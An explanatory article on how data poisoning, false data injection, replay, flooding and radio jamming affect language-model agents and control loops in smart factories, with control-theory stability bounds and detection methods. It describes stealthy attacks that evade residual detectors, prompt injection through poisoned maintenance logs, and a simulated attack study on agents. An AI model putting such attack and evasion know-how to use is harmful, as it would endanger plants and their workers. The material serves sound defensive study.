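# Data poisoning, denial of service and radio jamming against AI agents in smart factories

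## How an AI agent runs part of a factory, and where the three attacks reach it

In a smart factory, machines, sensors and planning software exchange data over a network so that software can adjust production while it runs. In some plants, AI agents now make some of these adjustments. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that reads its surroundings, chooses steps towards a goal and acts through tools, such as a database query or a command to a machine. Its decisions depend on the data it receives. An attacker can plant false material in what the agent learns from or looks up (data poisoning), or alter measurements and commands in transit (false data injection). Other attacks cut the agent off. Denial of service makes a network, device or model too slow or unavailable, often by flooding it with requests, and jamming does the same to a radio link through interference.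 Researchers have studied all of these attacks in related systems, but no published study appears to have tested them together on a single working factory agent.

### The levels of a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant by the Purdue model, which stacks equipment in levels according to its distance from the physical process. The model has levels 0 to 5 in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in December 2025 with agencies from six other countries. Level 0 holds sensors, along with actuators such as valves, motors and heaters. Level 1 holds local controllers, mainly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run a machine's fixed control program. Levels 2 and 3 hold supervisory systems. At level 2, operators watch and steer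 a single line through screens and control software. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the manufacturing execution system, which tracks production, and the historian, a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

*PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents with access to PLCs, describes how a PLC works in repeated cycles called scans. In each scan, the controller reads its sensor values, evaluates its program using stored state and the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. The process responds, and its response becomes the input to the next scan. Changing a setting, such as a target temperature (a setpoint), changes what the controller aims for without changing its program.

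A PLC scan typically takes milliseconds, while a language model may need seconds to answer. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) notes that in some industrial applications even a few milliseconds of delay undermine the system, and CISA warns that AI may not meet the timing requirements of control. The PLC therefore usually runs the fast control loop, and the agent operates at a level above it.

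CISA places predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Vendors have since launched products that sit closer to the machines.

### Who makes the change

The harm an attack can do depends on how much of the decision the plant has handed to the agent. In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only advises. In March, Honeywell (2026) launched the Experion Operations Assistant, which runs at level 2, inside the company's distributed control system, and uses language models to analyse plant data and warn operators of trouble. Honeywell reports that in pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant's predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded, but it does not report how many warnings were false. A person still decides whether to act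 on advice based on corrupted data, though CISA cautions that operators who rely on such a system can miss what it misses.

Other agents change targets or schedules themselves. Phaidra, a vendor of AI for cooling plants, describes a cloud service for the drug maker Merck that reads live data, calculates the best setpoints and writes them to the local building management system. The first demonstration, in one of four chiller plant buildings at West Point, Pennsylvania, was manual, with the agent sending recommendations. Honeywell (2026) introduced *Experion Cognition* in June after a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The product combines recommendations with automated decisions on abnormal situations.

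Scheduling agents are spreading in appliance factories. Yicai Global's *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification* reported in August 2025 that Midea's washing machine plant in Jingzhou runs 14 agents in 38 business scenarios under a central scheduler, the "factory brain". Newsgd's *Midea's AI agent factory sets new standard in manufacturing* lists scheduling, logistics, quality checks and maintenance among their tasks. For its refrigerator plant in Thailand, Midea (2026) claims 13 major agents in 25 scenarios and a 43% shorter order lead time, but does not state which changes the agents make without human approval. In such plants, one agent's output becomes another's input, so false information can also spread from agent to agent.

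*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a design for restraining an agent that adjusts the setpoints of an air-drying plant, of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms. The agent can change setpoints only through a single write path. Software on that path keeps every setpoint within fixed bounds, limits the size of each step and the total change per hour and overall, and makes the agent wait before it changes the setpoint again. The software reads each new value back to check it, and logs every command, including those it rejected.

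Learned controllers go further and move the actuators directly. At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a controller sets two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material of synthetic rubber. The controller is not a language model and learned by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, conference coverage sponsored by the vendor Yokogawa, operators used to adjust those valves about every 15 minutes. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator, and operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted before it got direct control. Early in 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. By ENEOS's account, it has been in routine use for more than four years, with rule-based limits and the plant's existing alarms and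 interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) in place.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned during those 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it. The page does not mention the security problem this creates. When unusual moves are normal, a strange valve position is poor evidence of an attack.

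Direct control by language models is still mostly limited to research. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an earlier system by Vyas and Mercangöz in which several language-model agents monitored sensor readings and adjusted actuators to regulate an industrial temperature. It also describes a language model that ran heating and ventilation about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

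Agents can also affect a machine before it runs. The Eigen Engineering Agent from Siemens (2026) writes PLC code and configures devices, and the company reports pilots at more than 100 firms. The agent takes no part in live control, but an error or a planted flaw in its output could end up in the control program.

*Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) grades industrial agents by capability, from tool assistance through task execution, scenario expertise and cross-process autonomy to self-evolution. For security, write access matters at least as much, since even a very capable agent without it can harm the plant only through the people who follow its advice. Michael Metzler, who manages cybersecurity for Siemens's factory business, says in Help Net Security's *How AI agents reshape industrial automation and risk management* that such agents work within guardrails, under a central orchestrator and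 with a human in the loop. The ENEOS column shows that the human's role can be reduced to pressing a stop button once people trust the controller.

### One cycle of a curing oven

Suppose a factory hardens the coating on metal parts in an oven at 180 °C. This example and its numbers are invented. A PLC holds the temperature using a wired sensor in the oven wall. A wireless thermometer hangs among the parts and reports every 15 seconds. The agent runs on a supervisory server and reads that thermometer, a maintenance log and messages from a scheduling agent. It may move the PLC's target temperature between 170 and 190 °C, by at most 5 degrees at a time, with ten minutes between changes. A separate cut-out switches the heaters off at 220 °C, whatever the agent or the PLC commands.

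One cycle, with nobody interfering, runs like this:

1. The thermometer measures 176 °C and transmits the value by radio.
2. A gateway receives it, adds a time stamp and passes it over the plant network to the server.
3. The agent gathers its inputs. The log contains a technician's note that this thermometer reads four degrees low. The scheduling agent's message gives 180 °C for the present batch.
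4. The language model combines the three and concludes that the parts are at 180 °C, so the target can stay. Without the note it would have raised the target.
5. Had it chosen a change, the write path would have checked the limits, written the new target to the PLC and read it back.
6. The PLC goes on comparing its wired sensor with the target, scan after scan, and adjusts the heaters.
7. The agent adds its decision to the log, where later cycles will find it.

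The attacks enter at different points of this cycle:

| Where | Attack | Effect on the oven's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link to the gateway | Jamming | The gateway decodes nothing, and the agent's last reading grows old |
| Thermometer, gateway or network path | False data injection | A reading of 165 °C arrives while the parts are at 180 °C |
| The same path | Replay (sending old, genuine measurements again) | Yesterday's steady 180 °C hides today's overheating |
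| Plant network or server | Flooding | Readings and commands arrive late or not at all |
| Maintenance log or training data | Poisoning | A false note about the thermometer distorts every later decision |
| Scheduling agent's messages | False data, and poisoning if the agent stores them | The agent picks the wrong target for the batch |
| Computer that runs the language model | Flooding, or inputs that force long computation | The decision comes after its moment has passed |
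| Write path to the PLC | False commands or flooding | The PLC receives a wrong target or keeps an outdated one |

The arrangement limits the damage in two ways. If the agent stops sending targets, the PLC keeps holding the last one. If the agent sends too high a target, the write path limits it to 190 °C, which may spoil a coating but stays well below the cut-out. CISA advises this kind of separation, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. If a plant saved a cable by having the PLC regulate from the wireless thermometer, it would lose part of this protection, because jamming could then disrupt the fast loop. Control theory addresses how much data loss such a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

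### Corrupted, late and missing data

Security engineers distinguish integrity from availability. Integrity is the protection of information against improper change, and availability is "timely and reliable access" to it, a definition CISA takes from the US standards institute NIST. Corrupted data are a failure of integrity and give the agent false information, while late or missing data are failures of availability and leave its information outdated or incomplete.

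Corrupted readings give the agent data that is complete and current but false. Suppose the attacker subtracts 15 degrees from every value. The agent reads 165 °C and raises the target to 185. Ten minutes later it reads 170 and raises the target again, to the ceiling of 190. In its log, these changes look like a sensible response to a cold oven. Comparing the readings with those from the wired sensor would expose the fraud, but only if the attacker has reached just one of the two instruments. An attacker could also attack the rule for choosing between instruments. At the plant in *Narrow and Deep*, the operating rules prefer the dew-point sensors because the humidity sensors are unreliable in very dry air. An attacker who could reverse such a rule in the agent's stored knowledge would not need to tamper with a sensor.

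A late reading describes the oven as it was earlier. While the oven warms at 3 degrees a minute, a five-minute-old value is 15 degrees too low, the same error as in the forged reading above. In a steady oven, the same delay would hardly matter. The agent can detect the delay by checking the time stamp, provided that nobody has altered it. A replay attack gives old values a new time stamp so that they pass for current ones. It belongs with corrupted data, even though every value was once correct.

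The harm from missing data depends on what the system uses in their place. Software that keeps the last value gives the agent late data without any warning. A language model may do worse by inventing a reading. CISA warns that AI can fabricate plausible but false data, and an invented 180 °C would corrupt the data from inside the system. Designers can instead prescribe a fail-safe state, which a machine enters when it can no longer trust or receive its data. In this state, the PLC holds 180 °C, the agent makes no changes, and the line stops after the current batch if the readings do not return. The attack then causes a stoppage instead of a ruined batch, though a stoppage is enough for some attackers.

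### Why poisoning and live false data blur together

False data injection and data poisoning both put false information in front of the agent, and writers often describe them together. *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* (2025), which also reports simulated attacks on agents in the CrewAI and LangFlow frameworks, lists data poisoning among techniques that manipulate "training data or input signals". False data injection puts false data into the stream and ends when the attacker leaves the channel. Poisoning can keep affecting the agent after the attacker has gone, because it corrupts what the system learns from, stores or later retrieves.

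A poisoned log entry might falsely record that the oven's thermometer reads ten degrees high. The agent then takes a true 180 °C for 170 °C and raises the target. Every measurement after the false entry is genuine and arrives on time, so a monitor that checks only the readings on the network detects nothing false. The repair also differs from that for live false data, which requires the plant to secure or replace a channel. After poisoning, the plant has to find and remove the false entries and perhaps retrain any model trained on them.

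Live false data can become poisoned data when the agent's system records it. A forged reading of 165 °C is live false data when it arrives, but it becomes poison once the historian has stored it and engineers have retrained a model on the historian's records. A false message from the scheduling agent also becomes poison if the oven agent keeps it in memory. Unlike a numerical reading, a log entry can contain an instruction as well as a false fact, and a language model may follow that instruction (prompt injection). Poisoning can also be accidental, as when a technician writes the wrong correction into the log, and CISA accordingly refers to "intentional or inadvertent" poisoning.

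### Jamming, flooding and the attacker's position

Jamming is a form of denial of service because it takes away availability, but it makes different demands on the attacker. To flood a server, an attacker must be able to send it messages, which requires some connection to it. Jamming acts earlier, at the moment of reception. A receiver can decode a signal only while

S / (N + J) ≥ θ,

where S is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, N the background noise, J the interference and θ a threshold that depends on the radio system. The jammer raises J. It needs no password and no network address, and encryption does not prevent it, since encryption protects the content of a message and not its arrival. What the jammer does need is range. Interference weakens with distance and through walls, and the distance that counts is the one to the receiver: for the oven's readings, that means the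 gateway rather than the thermometer. Many radio systems repeat a message that fails, so mild jamming may produce late data before it produces missing data.

The attacker's position therefore determines which attacks are possible. Someone with a transmitter outside the fence can jam the radio link, and can also forge or replay messages if the link does not authenticate them, but cannot access the maintenance log.

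An attacker on the network, perhaps through an office computer or a vendor's remote connection, can flood devices with traffic, alter readings in transit and send false commands wherever the plant does not verify the sender. Chigullapally and colleagues explain that this access is often too easy to gain, because many connected sensors ship with default passwords and plants postpone security updates that can require halting a production line.

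An attacker in the data supply may never touch the running plant. They could be a contractor who writes maintenance notes, or a supplier of training data or a finished model. They can poison what they supply, but usually have to wait for the system to take it in.

CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems standing inbound access. This closes much of the network route to an agent that only advises. But an agent that writes setpoints needs some path back into the plant, and a cloud service such as Phaidra's extends that path beyond the site. Pushing data outwards also doesn't protect the agent if the plant's own data is poisoned.

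### How to measure detection

An intrusion detection system is software that raises an alarm when network traffic or process values look like an attack. Its recall is the share of attacks it detects, TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks it flags and FN the number it misses. Its false positive rate is the share of normal cases it wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of false alarms and TN the number of normal cases it doesn't flag. Judging a detector takes both measures, since one that flags everything has perfect recall.

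Because attacks are rare, even a detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. The oven's thermometer sends 5,760 readings a day. If an attacker falsifies ten minutes of them, or 40 readings, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 38 falsified readings and about 57 genuine ones, so most of its alarms that day would be false. On days without an attack, all of its alarms would be false, and there would be more than two an hour. CISA therefore tells operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, and warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

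Recall also depends on whether the researchers count readings or attacks. A detector that catches only one reading in each ten-minute attack has a recall of 2.5% by reading and 100% by attack. For the oven, recall by attack may be more useful, provided the alarm comes before the agent has moved the target.

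## What control theory proves about missing and false measurements

Suppose the factory does without the cable, and the PLC controls the oven's heaters using readings from the wireless thermometer. A reading should arrive every 15 seconds, and the PLC adjusts the heaters each time one does. When a jammer blocks a reading, the PLC has to use old information. Control theorists have worked on this problem for years, mostly without AI in mind. For some control loops, they can prove how much blocking the loop can withstand and which false readings its alarms will miss. Their proofs start from equations for the process and the controller.

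### What a lost reading does to the oven

Let x be the oven's deviation from 180 °C. Assume that with a fresh reading the PLC halves x before the next reading is due, and that without one x grows by a fifth. The factors 0.5 and 1.2 are hypothetical. Most ovens settle at some temperature under constant power, but this one's temperature keeps moving away from 180 °C, as might happen if the coating gave off heat while hardening and hardened faster when hot. Theorists call such a process open-loop unstable, and lost data can then make the whole control loop unstable.

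If L of n readings fail to arrive, the deviation becomes

xₙ = 0.5ⁿ⁻ᴸ · 1.2ᴸ · x₀.

Take logarithms, divide by n and write p for the lost share L/n. The average growth per step is then

(1 − p) · ln 0.5 + p · ln 1.2 = −0.693 (1 − p) + 0.182 p,

which is negative as long as p stays below 0.693 / (0.693 + 0.182) = 0.79. With less than 79% loss in the long run, the typical deviation shrinks towards zero. *Event-Triggered Control over Unreliable Networks Subject to Jamming Attacks* (2015) reaches its stability result for more general loops in a similar way, by showing that the logarithm of a bound on the state falls without limit.

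The mean squared deviation sets a stricter threshold. If each reading goes missing independently with probability p, one step multiplies the expected square by

(1 − p) · 0.5² + p · 1.2² = 0.25 + 1.19 p,

and this is below 1 only when p is below 0.63. At 70% loss the two measures disagree completely. After 100 readings, a typical run that began 2 °C off target is within a thousandth of a degree of it, yet the root of the mean squared deviation is above 100 °C, because a few runs with long unlucky streaks outweigh all the others. (In a real oven the cut-out would have ended those runs.) *Mean-square boundedness of stochastic networked control systems with bounded control inputs* (2010) cites a general result of this kind by Schenato and colleagues: for unstable linear processes there is a threshold for the probability of independent losses, and below it a stabilising linear feedback exists.

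Streaks also matter within a single run. Ten consecutive losses, or two and a half minutes without a reading, turn a deviation of 2 °C into 2 × 1.2¹⁰ = 12.4 °C. Three fresh readings then bring it down to 1.5 °C. Over those 13 readings the loss is 77%, still under the threshold. If the same ten losses are spread out, with a fresh reading after the third, sixth and tenth, the oven again ends 1.5 °C from its target, because the order of the factors doesn't change their product. But the deviation never exceeds 3.5 °C, so a coating that tolerates 5 °C would survive the scattered losses but not the burst. If the deviation was upwards, 17 losses in a row, a little over four minutes, would bring the oven to its cut-out at 220 °C.

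If losses are independent and occur 20% of the time, the chance that ten given readings are all lost is about one in ten million. A jammer can cause such a streak at any time. If it then stays silent for the rest of the day, it has blocked only 10 of 5,760 readings, so the daily average loss rate looks very low, at 0.17%.

### A guarantee against any pattern of attack

De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, argued against treating an attack as random packet loss because doing so would ignore the attacker's intelligence. Their first condition limited only the total time under attack. In *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service* (2015), they limited both how often interruptions begin and how long they last, and left the attacker free to choose any pattern within those limits.

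They consider a process

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w,

where x is the list of numbers describing the state, u the control input and w an unknown disturbance. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B how it responds to the input. The controller sets u = Kx, using the last state that got through. K is a fixed gain that makes the loop stable when communication is perfect.

Between any two times τ and t, the attack must satisfy

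n(τ, t) ≤ η + (t − τ)/τ_D and |Ξ(τ, t)| ≤ κ + (t − τ)/T.

Here n counts the interruptions that begin in this period and |Ξ| is the total time blocked. In the long run, interruptions begin on average at least τ_D apart and block at most a share 1/T of the time. The constants η and κ allow for temporary bursts above those averages. The loop remains stable if

Δ/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂),

where Δ is the longest wait between transmission attempts during an attack. The rates ω₁ and ω₂ come from an energy-like measure of the deviation, V = xᵀPx. While data arrive on time and nothing disturbs the process, V shrinks at least at rate ω₁. While they don't, it grows at most at rate ω₂. To calculate the rates, the designer picks a symmetric positive definite matrix Q and solves ΦᵀP + PΦ + Q = 0 for P, with Φ = A + BK. Then

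ω₁ = (γ₁ − γ₂σ)/(2α₂) and ω₂ = 2γ₂/α₁,

where α₁ and α₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P, γ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, and γ₂ is the norm (the size) of the matrix 2PBK. The number σ is the error from outdated data that the design tolerates, relative to the state, and must be small enough to keep ω₁ positive.

After each interruption, the loop may run on old data for up to Δ longer, until the next attempt succeeds, so the share of time it runs on old data is at most s = 1/T + Δ/τ_D. The loop stays stable if the shrinking outweighs the growth, ω₁(1 − s) > ω₂s, which rearranges to the condition. The oven's 79% has the same form, with 0.693 and 0.182 in place of ω₁ and ω₂.

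The proof assumes that the process is linear, that the designer knows A, B and K, and that the sensors measure the whole state. An attack blocks measurements and commands at the same time, while the actuator holds its last command. The proof also assumes limits on the attacker, which De Persis and Tesi defend on the grounds that countermeasures such as spread-spectrum radio and filtering make some of the jamming fail.

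The bound is conservative, so a loop that violates the condition may remain stable under attack. For an unstable process with two state variables, De Persis and Tesi calculated that the loop could tolerate blocking about 3% of the time, or about 10% with a different gain K. In a simulation with the second gain, the loop stayed stable under random attacks that blocked about 42% of the time. Choosing a smaller σ raised the 3% to about 5%, but the controller then had to sample about twice as often.

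Stability also doesn't guarantee that deviations stay small. It holds for any finite η and κ, however large the bursts they permit, but the guaranteed limit on the deviation contains the factor e^(κ∗(ω₁+ω₂)/2), with κ∗ = κ + (1 + η)Δ, so the limit grows exponentially with the burst allowance. An oven can meet the stability condition and still spoil a batch while returning to 180 °C.

### Predictors, shared channels and limited jammers

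A controller that knows the process equations can do better than hold its last command. Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, let it simulate the process during an interruption and reset the simulation whenever a measurement arrives. The condition then becomes 1/T + Δ/τ_D < 1, with Δ now the regular sending interval, and the authors show that no controller can achieve a better general bound for this class of attacks. They also bound the gap between successful transmissions by Q + Δ, where this Q is a length of time:

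Q = (κ + ηΔ)/(1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D).

Suppose that for the oven Δ = 15 seconds, κ = 60 seconds and η = 1, and that interruptions begin once a minute on average and block half the time. The longest possible gap is then 315 seconds, which is longer than the uncorrected oven takes to reach its cut-out. Avoiding the cut-out during such a gap depends on how well the simulation matches the real oven, because the effect of any disturbance it leaves out can accumulate for over five minutes.

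Control loops are harder to protect when several share one radio channel. *Towards Stabilization of Distributed Systems under Denial-of-Service* (Feng, Tesi and De Persis, 2017) studies N coupled subsystems that transmit in turn. After an interruption, a full round has to pass before all of them have fresh data, so the wait in the condition grows from Δ to NΔ. For two unstable subsystems, the calculated limit was 1.75% blocked time, though a 20-second simulation remained stable with about 40% of transmissions failing. For three pendulums linked by springs, the limit was only 0.012%, but they also stayed stable under the same attack in simulation. In a second version of the scheme, the subsystems transmit only when their data has changed enough, and switch to regular turns once an attack begins. This reduced the number of transmissions in the two-subsystem simulation from 1,200 to 112. The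 second version tolerates the same amount of attack, but its guarantee is slightly weaker, since it ensures only that the system stays near the target rather than converging on it.

Cooperating agents may also need to agree on a common value, such as a shared production rate. In *Self-triggered coordination over a shared network under Denial-of-Service*, Senejohnny, Tesi and De Persis (2015) derived limits on attack frequency and duration within which agents still reach agreement.

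Jammers have limited energy, so they have reason to transmit selectively. *Networked Control under Random and Malicious Packet Losses* (Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa, 2016) models a reactive jammer, which transmits only when it detects a packet in the air. Operators may struggle to notice it because congestion and noise also cause packet losses. In the model, the attacker can jam at most κ + k/τ of k transmission attempts, where κ ≥ 0 and τ > 1 are constants. The attacker may also know which packets noise has already ruined. Suppose noise destroys 30% of packets and the attacker can jam 40%. The total loss is 58% if it jams packets at random, but 70% if it jams only packets that would otherwise get through.

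The defender can also spend energy. *Optimal Transmission Power Scheduling for Networked Control System under DoS Attack* (2024) models the chance of losing a packet as depending on both the attacker's energy and the sensor's transmission power, and optimises the power schedule and the control law together. It assumes that the attack energy varies randomly and independently from one step to the next, up to a maximum. A jammer that saved its energy for one long burst would violate that assumption.

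### Comparing readings with predictions

False readings arrive on time, so none of these conditions covers them. The usual way to look for them is to predict each measurement from the process equations and past data and examine the difference, which *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) defines as the residual, r = y − ŷ, with y the measured and ŷ the predicted value. The common chi-squared detector weighs the residual against its normal spread and raises an alarm if

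z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r > α,

where Σ is the covariance of r without an attack. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that, for normally distributed noise, the threshold α fixes the false alarm rate exactly.

If the oven's residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a threshold of α = 6.63 gives a false positive rate of 1% and raises an alarm whenever a reading is more than 1.3 °C from its prediction. An attacker who suddenly subtracts 15 °C from the reading produces z = 900 and triggers the alarm immediately.

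An attacker lowers the readings by a further 0.1 °C each time. Each step is too small to distinguish from the noise, and a predictor that corrects itself towards each new reading may follow the drift. After 25 minutes the error has reached 10 °C. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) studies attackers who slowly push a process towards an unsafe state like this. They also maintain the normal number of false alarms, because operators might find a sudden lack of alarms suspicious. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the process and the detector.

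*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) explains why tuning the threshold cannot solve this. If the attacker makes the false residuals follow the same distribution as genuine ones, the chi-squared detector cannot tell them apart. The detector also has no memory, so it is poor at detecting small, persistent shifts. A detector that adds up residuals over time would catch some slow drifts, but an attacker who reproduces the normal pattern over time could evade it too.

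A replay attack can go undetected with far less knowledge, since recorded data already contain realistic noise. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) shows that detection depends on a matrix that governs how the estimator and controller behave on replayed data. If that matrix is unstable, the mismatch between prediction and recording grows until the detector raises an alarm, but if it is stable, the mismatch dies away and the detector becomes useless. An oven held at a steady 180 °C for days gives an attacker plenty of suitable recordings.

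### A secret wobble in the heaters

The control theorists Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking as a reply to replay. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, keeps it secret, and checks whether the process responds as the equations predict. In the simplest form, as *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) sets it out,

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Bφₖ + wₖ,

where φₖ is the watermark at step k and wₖ the ordinary noise. In the oven, the PLC would raise and lower the heater power slightly at random. Yesterday's recording contains yesterday's wobble, so the response to today's is missing, and the residual becomes correlated with the watermark. The detector can test for that correlation.

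The watermark disturbs the process it protects. If the oven's temperature normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a watermark that adds an independent variation of 0.3 °C raises the mean squared deviation from 0.25 to 0.34, or by 36%. Doubling the watermark's standard deviation to 0.6 °C raises it by 144%. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) trades off detection against a standard penalty on the squares of deviations and control effort. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the problem as maximising the probability of detection under a fixed limit on lost performance. In the standard linear setting, the best gain K doesn't depend on the watermark's strength, so the loss is easy to calculate. The paper suggests this may explain why most research has stayed in that setting. For nonlinear plants, *A Nonlinear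 Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) derives an upper bound on the disturbance the watermark causes.

Watermarking also depends on secrecy, since an attacker who learns the signal and knows the equations could add the expected response to the recording. It does little against the patient attacker who alters live readings in 0.1 °C steps, because those readings still contain the expected response.

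### Dropping the highest and lowest values

An agent with several sources for the same quantity can defend against false measurements without using process equations. Suppose the oven agent receives the temperatures 179, 180, 181, 182 and 240 °C. Their average is 192.4 °C, and an agent that relied on it would cool the oven unnecessarily. If the agent first drops the highest and lowest values, the average is 181 °C, and it doesn't need to identify which source is false.

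Trimming no longer protects the agent if the attacker controls more sources than the agent trims at each end. With readings of 179, 180, 181, 240 and 240 °C, dropping one from each end leaves an average of about 200 °C. Dropping two from each end leaves the median, 181 °C. As long as the agent trims at least as many values from each end as there are false ones, and some remain, the result lies within the range of the honest readings. With five sources, the agent can therefore tolerate at most two false ones. The sources also have to fail independently. If four thermometers report through one gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway can falsify all four readings.

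Agents that exchange values repeatedly until they agree need extra protection, because honest agents can pass on an error. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes the standard rule, called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). Each agent discards the F largest of its neighbours' values that are above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F, and does the same with the F smallest values below its own. It then takes a weighted average of the remaining values and its own. F is an upper bound on the number of misbehaving neighbours, and *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) notes that such rules require the designer to know it in advance. Researchers have also applied the idea of discarding extreme values to federated learning, where several sites train one model together.

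Whether the honest agents agree depends on who can hear whom. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. This prevents two groups from each discarding the other's values as extreme and never converging. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that (2F + 1)-robustness is enough when each honest agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours, meaning neighbours that may tell different agents different things. Some 2F-robust networks fail to reach agreement. For F = 1, this condition requires a 3-robust network, which takes at least five agents. Five agents that all hear one another are enough.

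The survey also gives the classical result that, under any method, a network can tolerate Byzantine agents only if they number fewer than a third of all agents and fewer than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Four fully connected agents could therefore tolerate one Byzantine agent among them, but they would need a more elaborate procedure than W-MSR. W-MSR needs a fifth agent, but each agent can apply its rule without knowing the whole network. If at most F agents in the whole network are malicious but send everyone the same false value, the exact requirement is (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, a finer measure that also counts how many agents have enough outside neighbours.

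*Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) warns that these requirements may be hard to meet in practice, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) calls the general structure of robust networks an open problem. According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), trimming in a network with too few links can prevent agreement even when no agent misbehaves, because agents may discard every value they receive.

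Jamming can also remove the guarantee against a single agent that sends false measurements. Five fully connected agents have ten links. The network stays 3-robust if jamming blocks one link, but it loses 3-robustness, and the guarantee with it, if jamming blocks two links that have no agent in common. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) describes a variant for changing networks that requires robustness only over a window of time, not at every step. This helps if interruptions are short compared with the window.

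### When a language model makes the decision

If a language model chose the heater power, De Persis and Tesi's condition could not be applied, because the model has no fixed gain K from which to calculate ω₁ and ω₂. With a linear controller, a reading wrong by 1 °C changes the command by a known amount. A language model may ignore the same error, or shut the line down because of one sentence in the maintenance log. It may also answer differently when given the same reading again. When data go missing, the theory assumes a prescribed response, such as holding the last command, but a language model may invent a value. No published stability condition appears to cover this case.

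*Data-driven control of network systems* (2025) reviews controllers that engineers design from recorded data, and *Resilient control under denial-of-service and uncertainty* (2024) develops a controller that learns a near-optimal policy despite uncertain dynamics. Although these controllers are based on data, both papers still assume a mathematically defined class of processes and attacks, and the second also assumes a limit on how often attacks begin. Neither result extends to a controller whose input mixes readings, notes and messages.

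Residual detection carries over better to AI agents, because the oven follows the same physics whoever sets its target. A predictor can use the commands that reach the heaters and ignore how the agent arrived at them. A watermark can also work if the PLC adds it, whereas an agent that may change its target only every ten minutes would have only six chances an hour to add one. But neither method can check a technician's note that the thermometer reads ten degrees high, because no equation predicts what the note should contain.

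Trimming is also hard to apply to text. The standard rule assumes that each agent's state is a single number, as *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) points out. Researchers have extended it to lists of numbers, but written explanations of a fault have no highest or lowest value to discard. The bound F is also doubtful, because if five agents run on the same language model and read the same poisoned log, one false entry can mislead all five.

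The original arrangement, in which the PLC regulates from the wired sensor, avoids much of this. An engineer can treat the agent's limited target changes as a bounded disturbance, like w in De Persis and Tesi's equation. If the inner loop is linear and stable, its deviation stays bounded whatever the language model outputs.

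## Simulated attacks on language-model agents in a model factory

No stability proof covers a language model that chooses setpoints, so evidence about such agents has to come from experiments. Sami Shrestha, Chipiliro Banda and three colleagues reported the experiment closest to a factory in *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* (*Computers*, October 2025). They built a monitoring agent in two software frameworks and attacked both versions. A separate detector caught half of the attacks in one framework and fewer in the other. These figures need caution because the paper doesn't state how many cases the team tested.

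### A factory made of software

The factory was entirely simulated. Software sensors supplied temperature, pressure, vibration and humidity readings, and the researchers set the values that counted as normal.

One version ran in CrewAI, an open-source framework in which language-model agents have separate roles and hand work to one another. It had five agents between an input and an output node. One monitored the sensors, one responded when a value crossed its threshold, one generated the attacks, one ran the detector, and one analysed the results. The other version began as a chain of four nodes (sensor input, prompt, language model and output) in LangFlow, a drag-and-drop tool for building conversational workflows. LangFlow's interface was too limited, so the team moved this version to a Python program that still used LangFlow's libraries.

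Both versions passed the readings to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt described the model as a safety monitor in a smart industrial environment. Its instructions were to summarise the conditions, judge whether the system was operating normally, and act automatically, for example by ordering a shutdown if the temperature was too high. The prompt did not mention that a reading might be false.

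The output node displayed the model's decision, but Shrestha and colleagues describe no simulated process that responded to it. Their experiment can therefore show that an attack misled the model, but not what the attack would have done to a machine.

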